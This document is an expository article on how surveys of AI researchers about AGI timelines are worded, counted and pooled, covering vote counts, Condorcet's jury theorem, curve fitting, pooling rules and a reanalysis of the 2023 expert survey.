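In another, much better-known count from the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" when asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

The 475 respondents cited in most reports are the total for the whole survey, but people chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions had a response rate in that range, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people. In the chapter on embodied AI, AAAI warns that the respondents selected themselves.

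The question mentions no date. It also covers only one route to AGI, so a respondent can doubt that route and still expect AGI soon. Her chance of AGI by some year has two parts:

P(AGI) = P(scaling is enough) + P(scaling is not enough) × P(another route works, given that scaling is not enough)

Two hypothetical respondents both see a 20% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2040, so both tick "unlikely". One thinks that if scaling falls short, researchers have a 60% chance of finding the missing idea in time. Her total probability of AGI by 2040 is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60, or 68%. The other puts the chance of finding the idea at 5%, so his total is 24%. The survey records the same answer for both, although she expects AGI by 2040 and he doesn't.

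The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. The AAAI panel worked on its study between summer 2024 and spring 2025. If a laboratory later combined larger models with a new training method, some respondents would call the result scaling and others would call it the new idea they had in mind.

Journalists dropped some of the answer's caution when they repeated it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* turned "unlikely" into a belief that scaling "will not lead" to AGI, and its headline referred only to language models, not to current approaches in general. IBM's *Beyond big models* reported the finding as a belief that deep learning alone isn't enough. Fortune (2025) kept closer to the wording, but an article on whether superhuman AI is coming soon cited it as a sign that most academics side with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

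Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance can fairly call it unlikely, but would be wrong to say it will not happen. If the 76% of respondents who answered "unlikely" meant a chance below 50%, and the other 24% would all have given 50% or more, the average chance that scaling is enough, across all respondents, could be anywhere from 12% to 62%.

### A breakthrough needed, and soon

The online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives the shares below, from which the numbers of people follow:

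| When AGI will exist | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| Never | 3.9% | 4 |
| All other answers | 30.1% | 31 |

The poll also asked what AGI would require. Of the 103 respondents, 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. The 95% interval for the 52.4% runs from about 43% to 62%, so even if the sample were random, this result wouldn't show that most researchers think a breakthrough is needed.

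Of the 103 researchers, 68 said that AGI already exists or will within five years, and 54 said that it needs a breakthrough. Those numbers add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. Someone who saw only the answers about a breakthrough could wrongly conclude that researchers think AGI is a long way off. Even if all 31 people in the last row expected AGI only after 2031, the middle respondent would still have answered "in three to five years".

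The 22.3% who think AGI already exists are also easy to misread. Someone can reasonably say it exists under a definition that requires only "a wide range" of tasks, because today's systems write, translate and program well. The same person could deny that any system meets LEAP's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The count reflects how people read the definition as much as what machines can do. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also takes it as a sign of disagreement over what AGI means.

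A few respondents seem to have answered loosely. Of all respondents, 23 believe AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough for it, so at least three gave inconsistent answers. Six people (5.9%) said that superintelligence exists, although the poll defined it as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

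The best argument for counting votes comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, vote on a question with a right and a wrong answer. Each of them is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is the chance of getting more than *n*/2 correct votes:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

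C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* voters are right. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards one if *p* is above one half and falls towards zero if *p* is below one half.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
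| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Condorcet's jury theorem supports trusting the majority only when voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Experts forecasting AI may not meet either condition.

Experts share many of their errors, so their votes aren't independent. Suppose the published evidence has a 70% chance of supporting the right answer. Each expert is right 80% of the time when it does, but only 20% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, each expert is right 62% of the time (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), which seems to meet Condorcet's condition. But a majority of 25 experts is right almost exactly as often as the evidence supports the right answer, 70% of the time, and a majority of 2,500 does no better. If the experts were independent, a majority of 25 would be right considerably more often.

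News can have the same effect as misleading papers. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition or a test. Cybernews began its poll a few weeks later. No one has shown that the two statements influenced the answers, but if they did, the 23 people who said that AGI exists did not all reach that view independently.

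Competence is even harder to establish. Being right more than half the time about past AI milestones doesn't mean being right more than half the time about AGI by 2040, and nobody has a track record on that question.

A deeper problem is that jurors vote on something that has already happened, and each may have noticed a different clue, while much of the uncertainty about 2040 comes from things that haven't happened yet, such as wars, investment decisions and discoveries. Suppose ten excellent forecasters all know that an event has a 20% chance. If they vote on whether it will happen, all ten vote no, and the result leaves out the 20%, which is the useful thing they know. There is a 20% chance that all ten are wrong, and adding another thousand excellent forecasters wouldn't reduce it.

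### The discursive dilemma

Counting votes causes another problem when a forecast depends on several steps. Three invented experts, Gita, Hugo and Iris, consider whether growth in computing power will bring AGI by 2035. They agree that it will only if computing power keeps growing at its present rate and that growth is enough to produce AGI in time.

| Expert | Growth will continue | If it does, it will be enough | AGI by 2035 through growth in computing power |
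|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugo | Yes | No | No |
| Iris | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Someone can cite the votes on the premises to claim that experts expect AGI by 2035, or cite the vote on the conclusion to claim the opposite.

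In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that any voting rule will sometimes produce such conflicts if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, gives each voter equal weight, and decides each proposition solely from the votes on it, using the same method for all propositions.

The conflict is much smaller when experts give probabilities instead of votes. Suppose each yes in the two premise columns stands for 90% and each no for 20%. Multiplying the two premises gives 81% for Gita's conclusion and 18% each for Hugo's and Iris's, an average of 39%. The average for each premise is 67%, and multiplying those averages gives 44%. The two methods now differ by five percentage points, rather than giving opposite answers.

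The same mistake is easy to make with the Cybernews poll. Most respondents said that AGI is here or at most five years away, and most said that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. These results don't show that most researchers expect the breakthrough by 2031. Based on the published shares, anywhere from 19 to 54 of the 103 respondents could have given both answers, and some of those may have said that AGI already exists.

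### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to correct for majorities that are wrong in a predictable way. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. The analyst then chooses the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted, even if it isn't the most popular one.

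One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but realise that many others will say yes. Suppose 65% say yes and predict on average that 80% of people will agree with them, while the other 35% say no and predict on average that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is then 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70, or 76.5%. Only 65% said yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

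To see why the method works, suppose a share *a* of people would vote yes if yes were true, and a smaller share *b* if it were false. Respondents know both shares but can't be certain which case they are in, so their predictions of the yes vote lie between *b* and *a*. The actual yes vote is either *a* or *b*, so it is above the average prediction if yes is true and below it if yes is false. In tests on questions with known answers, including state capitals, general knowledge and skin lesions, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

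The argument lacks support for a question such as whether HLMI will exist by 2040. Nobody has seen how researchers vote in worlds where HLMI is 14 years away and in worlds where it isn't, so respondents can't know *a* and *b*. There may also be no equivalent of the person who knows about Harrisburg.

The method can instead favor a minority's answer because its members know they are in the minority. Suppose 30% of respondents work at frontier companies, expect HLMI by 2040 and correctly predict that 30% of respondents will say yes. The other 70% say no and, having little contact with the companies, predict that only 10% will say yes. The method chooses yes because the actual yes vote, 30%, is higher than the average prediction, 16%. It would do so whether the company researchers had seen decisive evidence or had merely persuaded each other.

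Even when it works well, the method gives an answer without a probability. It is more useful for finding a minority worth questioning, because an organiser can ask the people who gave a surprisingly popular answer what they know that others don't. This requires each person to vote and to predict how others will vote. In its question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, LEAP asked panelists to predict the panel's votes in 2030, but not which scenario they themselves expected, so the method can't be applied to their answers.

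### When a count is informative

Counting votes works for questions about what people want, because the answers aren't estimates of a probability. In the Cybernews poll, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. In total, 55% of this sample wanted to slow or temporarily suspend development, but the interval is 45% to 64%, so again we can't tell whether most researchers do.

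Counts of priorities are also legitimate if they aren't read as forecasts. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The answer given in the title is "Our survey suggests not". But the survey counted only each researcher's greatest worry, and even malicious use, one of the most common answers, was chosen by only 11%. A researcher who sees a 15% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening. In the Cybernews poll, more than four in ten researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy, but Playtech reports that only 20.4% named AI systems with the wrong goals as the greatest danger of the next ten years.

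A count can also disprove a claim that no expert holds some view, even if only a few experts hold it. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk between 60% and 80%. Their answers disprove the claim that no serious academic considers such an outcome likely. But three professors from one university are poor evidence that the risk is that high, and others in the survey considered it low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group answered that too little is known to make any estimate, a view that a yes-or-no vote could not have recorded.

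## Combining individual answers into one forecast

An analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves into one, which keeps the probabilities that a vote count leaves out. In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast depended very little on the type of curve but considerably on the rule for pooling the curves. Whether the HLMI and FAOL answers were merged changed the 50% date by decades.

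### Fitting a curve to three points

A gamma curve has only two numbers that can be adjusted, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's three points but usually misses the third. The analyst therefore needs a loss function, a rule for weighing one miss against another.

For each respondent, Grace and colleagues chose the gamma curve that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's at the three points.

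Fitting a gamma curve to a respondent's answers by minimising squared error can erase the chance he gives to a very long wait. A hypothetical respondent might answer 18 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 150 years for 90%, perhaps because he expects one research programme to succeed around year 20 and sees no good alternative if it fails. A gamma curve through his first two points is so steep that it practically reaches 100% by year 30. At 150 years it is ten points above his 90%, which adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error. A curve through his last two points is so flat that it is already at about 48% after 18 years. That is 38 points above his 10% and adds about 14 times as much error. The method therefore favours the steep curve, which leaves almost no probability of a wait longer than 150 years, although he gave that a 10% chance.

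A fitted curve can overshoot a respondent's 90% point by many years and add little to the squared error, because a probability can't exceed 100% and the curve is therefore at most ten points too high. The same holds for a curve that is still at 0% when the respondent says 10%. Each of these misses adds at most 0.01 to the squared error, while a miss at the 50% point can add up to 0.25. Adamczewski found this pattern in the worst ESPAI fits, where the curve matched two points exactly and badly missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

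He prefers log loss. If the respondent's probability is *p* and the curve's is *q*, the loss at that point is:

−[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

The loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches 0% or 100% while *p* stays fixed. The ESPAI respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years got a curve with 99.98%. That curve is off by about ten points, and so is a curve that gives 60% where someone said 50%, so squared error treats them alike. Log loss makes the first miss about 26 times as bad, measured by how far each loss exceeds its minimum. That seems right, because 50% and 60% are similar opinions, whereas 99.98% removes almost all of the respondent's 10% doubt.

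For the invented respondent, fitting with log loss gives a much flatter gamma curve, with about 30% at both 18 and 20 years and about 90% at 150. This curve preserves his doubt but fits his first two answers poorly. Only a more adjustable curve can match all three. Adamczewski's "flexible" curves do this by interpolation, drawing a smooth line through the given points. The method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check his results.

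Half of the gamma fits were acceptable or better, but Adamczewski estimates that using squared error fitted more than 15% of the data extremely badly. In one example, which was worse than about five in six of the other fits, the odds at the 10% point were off by a factor of 13. Yet switching to log loss hardly changed the combined curve, and using flexible curves changed it barely more. Two other standard families, the Weibull and the generalised gamma, also made little difference. He suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. He released his code with the reanalysis, so anyone can repeat the test. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced the reanalysis in December 2024.

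### Dates beyond the last answer

The choice of curve matters more for dates far beyond the years that respondents considered. Suppose someone gives the median answers to the fixed-years question on FAOL: 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Three common families match the last two answers exactly and come close to the first:

| Family | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years | Years until a 50% chance |
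|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | About 140 |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | About 160 |
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | About 230 |

Her answers don't favour one of these dates over another. At least half of the fixed-years group gave FAOL a chance of 10% or less within 50 years, so their 50% dates came from the shape of the gamma curve, not from their answers. The problem is worse at higher probabilities. The combined FAOL curve reaches 80% in 2843, more than 800 years after the survey, and that year should not be read as an expert forecast.

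If a decision depends on a year the questionnaire asked about, the analyst can pool the raw probabilities without using a curve. Curves are needed to combine fixed-years answers with fixed-probabilities answers. They are also needed to compare survey rounds, because "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each round.

### Three rules for pooling probabilities

Once every respondent has a probability for a given year, the analyst can pool the probabilities by taking their arithmetic mean, their median or the geometric mean of their odds. To calculate the last of these, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability.

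If three experts say 2%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 112/3, or about 37%, and the median is 20%. The odds are 0.0204, 0.25 and 9. Their product is 0.0459 and its cube root is 0.358, which corresponds to a probability of 0.358/1.358, or about 26%. Changing one answer at a time shows what each rule responds to:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 20%, 90% | 37% | 20% | 26% |
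| 0.1%, 20%, 90% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| 2%, 40%, 90% | 44% | 40% | 33% |
| 2%, 20%, 99% | 40% | 20% | 44% |

The median depends only on the middle answer. The mean moves a little when any expert changes an answer. The geometric mean of odds moves a lot when an expert who was already fairly sure becomes surer. That sensitivity is an advantage only if such experts' answers reflect what they believe.

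The analyst has to multiply odds, because multiplying probabilities gives inconsistent results. The LessWrong discussion *aggregating forecasts* has an example in which Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%. The geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to a 95.2% chance of rain. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which add up to only 93.5% instead of 100%.

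### Arguments for the mean and for the odds

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the same site, describes someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If one expert is right and the listener has no idea which, the probability is the average, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Someone who used that figure to price a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens would charge $3.20 for something worth $5.50.

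The mean also keeps the probabilities of separate periods consistent. Two invented experts divide the future like this:

| | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2060 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Kira | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The mean of the two people's chances for HLMI between 2040 and 2060 is 24.5%. Subtracting their average for "before 2040" from their average for "before 2060" gives the same figure. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling their chances for the middle period directly gives 20%, but subtraction gives 41% (50% by 2060 minus 9% by 2040).

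The best argument for pooling odds with the geometric mean is that the result is the same whether the analyst pools before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose the experts who said 2%, 20% and 90% learn something that multiplies everyone's odds by four. Their answers become 7.5%, 50% and 97%, and the geometric mean of their odds is also multiplied by exactly four. The order does matter when averaging probabilities, since averaging the new answers gives 52%, but applying the evidence to the old average of 37% gives 70%. Like the geometric mean of odds, the median gives the same result in either order, at least with an odd number of experts.

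Neither argument is decisive, because each fits a different situation. The mean makes sense if the experts hold rival theories and at most one is right, while pooling the odds makes sense if they all reason well from partly different evidence. When one researcher in ESPAI says 90% and another says 2%, the disagreement more likely comes from rival theories or different readings of the question than from each knowing facts the other doesn't.

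Tests on questions with known answers favour the geometric mean of odds, though the forecasters were more experienced than the people who answer AI surveys. This method scored better than the mean and the median in two large comparisons, one by Ville Satopää and colleagues and one on questions from Metaculus. In an older experiment, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the method did about as well as the mean. None of these tests involved people answering a 15-minute questionnaire about events decades away.

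### Averaging years

All the rules so far hold the year fixed and combine probabilities. An analyst can also hold the probability fixed and combine the years in which the experts' forecasts reach it. On a graph with years along the bottom, the first method averages vertically and the second horizontally.

The horizontal mean is useless for ESPAI because a few extreme answers can determine it. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Across the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities group, that mean implies a total of 1.15 million years, so one answer of a million years would account for most of it. For a 90% chance, the mean was 457,000 years. Four answers of "never", each recorded as 100 million years, would be enough to produce that mean.

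Limiting how late a year respondents can give does not fully protect the mean from distant answers. Müller and Bostrom accepted no year after 5000, yet a few distant answers were enough to make the mean rank two of their groups in the opposite order from the median. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among participants in the AGI conferences and 2050 among the most cited authors, while the means were 2073 and 2072.

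Even without outliers, the horizontal mean can make experts look surer than they are. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that the event will happen by 2033, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2037, and another gives the same chances for 2073, 2075 and 2077. Averaging their years gives 2053, 2055 and 2057, so under the combined forecast the event will almost certainly happen in the mid-2050s, which both experts think is almost impossible. Averaging their probabilities gives a chance of about 50% that it will happen by any given year between 2040 and 2070, which accurately reflects their disagreement.

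*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares vertical averaging, which averages the experts' probabilities for each year, with horizontal averaging, which averages their quantiles (the years at which their forecasts reach a given probability). It shows that both methods give the same average date, but horizontal averaging always gives a smaller spread. This can be an advantage, since vertical averaging can exaggerate the uncertainty of experts who largely agree. The paper found evidence for horizontal averaging in professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. That evidence may not apply to AI forecasts, because AI researchers routinely differ by a factor of ten, while economists forecasting next year's inflation seldom do.

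*Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) was less favourable to horizontal averaging. It checked combined forecasts from 49 studies in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level rejected the claim that the horizontal average was statistically accurate. If it had been accurate in all 49, two or three rejections would have been expected by chance.

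### Why the two medians agree

Taking the median of the experts' probabilities for each year gives the same combined forecast as taking the median of their years for each probability. Adamczewski noticed this and asked readers for a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* had already proved it under certain conditions, and the proof is short when the number of experts is odd and their curves rise continuously with no flat stretches.

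If there are 2*m* + 1 experts and *p* is the median of their probabilities for year *t*, then at least *m* + 1 of them give *t* a probability of *p* or less. Because their curves only rise, these experts reach *p* in year *t* or later. (An expert whose curve never reaches *p* counts as later than all who do.) Similarly, at least *m* + 1 experts give *t* a probability of *p* or more, and they reach *p* in year *t* or earlier. The median of the years in which the experts reach *p* is therefore *t*.

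With an even number of experts, the median probability by a given year and the median year for a given probability can imply different forecasts, because the analyst has to average the middle two answers. Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance by 2050 and reaches 40% in 2080, while another gives 60% by 2050 and reaches 40% in 2045. The median probability by 2050 is 40%, but the median year for reaching 40% is 2062.5. With hundreds of respondents, the middle two answers are usually close together, so the difference hardly matters.

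According to the same paper, the median is also better calibrated than the mean when experts are independent and well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The mean of such experts' forecasts tends to be too cautious. But nobody knows whether AI researchers are well calibrated about HLMI, and they are certainly not independent.

The median works badly when opinion is split into two camps, as it is on FAOL by 2080 and 2100. If 51 of 100 experts say 2% and 49 say 95%, the median is 2%. If two experts then switch from 2% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises only from 48% to 49%. Reporting only the 2% median would also hide the fact that almost half the panel thinks the event is very likely.

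### Zeros, ones and winsorizing

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds together, and an answer of 0% means odds of zero. A single answer of 0% among a thousand therefore makes the combined forecast 0%. A single answer of 100% makes it 100%, and if both occur, the result is undefined.

Such answers are frequent in ESPAI. The median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0%, so at least half of the people who saw that question gave an answer that could have forced the combined forecast to 0% by itself. Many fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% in most years that the difference is lost in computer arithmetic. Rounding makes this worse for high probabilities. Standard software can store 0.000000000000000001 but rounds one minus that number to exactly 1, so an extremely high probability becomes a certainty while an equally extreme low one doesn't become zero. Adamczewski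 concluded that he couldn't use the rule on these data as they stood.

Winsorizing gets around the problem by replacing the most extreme values with less extreme ones. An analyst might turn everything below 1% into 1% and everything above 99% into 99%. The case for doing so is that few people who type "0" into a web form would bet their house against a penny. Most probably mean "very unlikely". The case against is that the cut-off is arbitrary and can determine the answer, as with three experts who say 0%, 20% and 90%:

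| Lowest and highest values allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 39% |
| 1% and 99% | 22% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 12% |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 6% |

For this reason Adamczewski rejects winsorizing for headline results, but he used it to examine the mean. For both HLMI and FAOL, the plain mean of the curves was close to the geometric mean of odds with probabilities winsorized at about 10% and 90%. Taking the mean therefore treats 1% and 0.01% almost as if they were 10%. He considers this extreme because the questionnaire itself asks for people's 10% and 90% dates. This is a real weakness of the mean for events that most experts consider very unlikely, but a much smaller one when the chance of HLMI is near 50%.

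### Extremizing

Some forecasters also extremize, which means pushing a pooled probability away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than one. With *a* = 1.73, a pooled 70% becomes 81%, and the 26% from the earlier example becomes 14%.

Extremizing makes sense if experts hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that raises the chance to 70%, multiplying the odds by 7/3. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds by 7/3 twice and reach 84%. Pooling gives only 70%, because neither expert knows what the other has found, and extremizing with *a* = 2 raises this to 84%. If both had read the same article, 70% would already be right, and extremizing would count the article twice.

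Satopää and colleagues found that the best-scoring power in the data they analysed was between 1.2 and 3.9. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden gave a theoretical reason for extremizing, and in their setup a power of 1.73 has the best worst-case guarantee. But an analyst who writes as Simon M found an example where extremizing didn't improve the forecasts. The best power depends on how much evidence the experts share, and a range from 1.2 to 3.9 is too wide to help much with a new group.

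Choosing 50% as the starting point is a further assumption. If two experts both start from 10% and find separate evidence that raises their estimates to 20%, their combined evidence supports 36%. Extremizing away from 50% with *a* = 2 instead lowers the forecast to 6% when it should rise. There is no agreed starting point for HLMI by 2040.

Extremizing a whole curve leaves the 50% date unchanged and pulls the other dates towards it. With *a* = 1.73, the new curve reaches 20% in the year when the old one reached 31%, and 80% when the old one reached 69%. The new curve therefore implies more certainty about the timing than the experts expressed. That is hard to justify for AI researchers, who learn mostly from the same papers and products and whose answers shift with the form of the question.

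### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The combined results for 2023 differ greatly depending on which of these choices the analyst makes:

| Answers | Curve | Pooling | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Grace and colleagues' results, and the third is Adamczewski's. Compared with HLMI alone, his 20% date is 17 years later and his 50% date is 26 years later, but his 80% date is seven years earlier. Two separate changes produce this odd pattern.

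Merging the questions causes most of the move in the 50% date. When Adamczewski kept them apart and used medians and flexible curves, his 50% dates were very similar to the published ones. If the questions are instead merged with equal weights and the answers are still pooled by taking the mean, the combined curve is halfway between the two published mean curves. Interpolating between the dates in the table puts its 50% point somewhere in the 2070s.

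The 80% date is early because it comes from the median. In 2110 the mean curve is at 80% for HLMI and just under 50% for FAOL, so a merged mean would be only about 65%. The merged median reached 80% seven years earlier. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, including single jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, the median starts below the mean, then rises more steeply and overtakes it. A few people who expect the event very soon raise the mean in early years, and a few who expect it very late or not at all lower it in later years. Neither group affects the median much.

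Readers often confuse the two rules. For example, Sarma and colleagues call 2047 a median estimate, but it is the year in which the *mean* of the curves reaches 50%. The mistake is harmless at 50%, where the two rules give nearly the same year for HLMI, but it could mislead at 20% or 80%.

Adamczewski has high confidence that flexible curves are an improvement and moderate confidence in merging. His confidence in using the median is "very low", and he calls the mean a reasonable option. Quoting 2048 and 2103 as the survey's corrected results therefore overstates his confidence in them.

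### Whether to merge HLMI and FAOL

Adamczewski argues for merging HLMI and FAOL because their definitions, taken literally, describe nearly the same event, so he treats them as two wordings of one question. He also makes the practical argument that one number will end up in the headlines whatever the researchers do, and if they don't choose it, readers will pick the one they like. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the FAOL date. The press also favors HLMI. For example, the PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* omits FAOL's 2116.

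He also points out that the survey already merges answers from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, although those answers differ by 17 years. If a large difference in answers is a reason not to merge, the two forms should have been kept separate too.

Averaging the two question forms is easier to justify than merging HLMI with FAOL. The two forms use the same definition word for word, so a gap between them can only be measurement error, and averaging is a sensible response to errors of unknown direction. The gap between HLMI and FAOL may also be an error, but nobody has shown what causes it. If many people in the FAOL group were thinking of employers actually replacing their staff, merging mixes forecasts of two different events, and the merged date of 2073 isn't a forecast of either.

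The merged date also depends on how much weight each question gets, which the evidence doesn't determine. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal influence. Equal weight is a natural choice, but a reader may have good reasons to choose differently. The mean curves give a little over a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a little under a 20% chance of FAOL. Equal weights give a merged chance of about 35%. Putting three-quarters of the weight on HLMI raises it to about 43%, and putting one-quarter on HLMI lowers it to about 28%.

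Where there is room, the two dates should therefore be reported separately, with the merged date and its weights added on another line. An average that includes forecasts for automating every occupation doesn't help a reader who wants to know when office software could do most of a clerk's tasks. If there is room for only one result, the merged date is better than HLMI alone because it at least reflects both halves of the survey. AI Impacts seems to have kept the dates separate so far. It welcomed the reanalysis and, according to Adamczewski, planned to use his code in future rounds, but Portfolio's account of the 2024 round still gives one date for tasks and another for occupations.

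### A default and a sensitivity table

For a large survey of AI researchers, the mean of the probabilities given for each year is the best default. It can handle answers of 0% and 100%, keeps forecasts for different periods consistent, and doesn't jump when opinion is divided. A careless or mischievous respondent has little effect, since one answer among 800 can move the mean by at most an eighth of a percentage point. For a small group of practised forecasters who never answer 0% or 100%, the geometric mean of odds is probably better, because the tests on settled questions involved people like them. Extremizing is justified only if there is evidence that it would have improved similar people's forecasts on similar questions, and there is no such evidence for AI timelines.

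The median belongs next to the mean, because a gap between them shows that the answers are lopsided. The raw fixed-years answers from 2023 allow this comparison without any curve-fitting:

| Chance of the event | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
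| FAOL within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

The choice of rule changes the forecast for HLMI within 20 or 40 years by about five points, which would affect few decisions, but for FAOL within 20 years the mean is six times the median.

A sensitivity table shows how far the result moves when the analyst changes one choice and leaves the rest alone. For the 2023 survey, it could look like this:

| Choice | Default | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
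|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | Through all three points | Gamma | Very small |
| Pooling rule | Mean of probabilities | Median | FAOL within 20 years falls from 12% to 2%, HLMI from 35% to 30% |
| Definition | HLMI and FAOL separate | Merged with equal weights | One 50% date in the 2070s instead of 2047 and 2116 |
| Form of the question | Both forms together | Each form alone | 50% date for HLMI becomes 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047 |
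| Extremizing | None | *a* = 1.73 | Same 50% date, with the 20% and 80% dates closer to it |

An official who would start retraining programmes at a 5% chance of FAOL by 2043 would start them if she used the mean forecast, but not if she used the median. No pooling rule can settle which she should use. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher answers, with 15% of respondents putting the chance at 30% or more. She needs to find out whether those people know something the rest don't.

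## Weighing experts by their past accuracy

The 15% of respondents who put the chance of FAOL by 2043 at 30% or more may know something their colleagues don't, or they may be poor forecasters. Their past forecasts could help show which is true, if enough of them have resolved. If one expert's record is much better than another's, an analyst has a reason to give the first expert more weight.

### The Brier score

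For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. Some researchers double these numbers, so scores are comparable only if they use the same scale.

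The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she reports 90% or 50% instead, her expected score rises to 0.25, which is worse.

Raw scores also depend on how hard the questions were, since anyone can score well on easy ones. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) therefore compares each forecaster with others who answered the same question, and averages the scores over the days the question was open.

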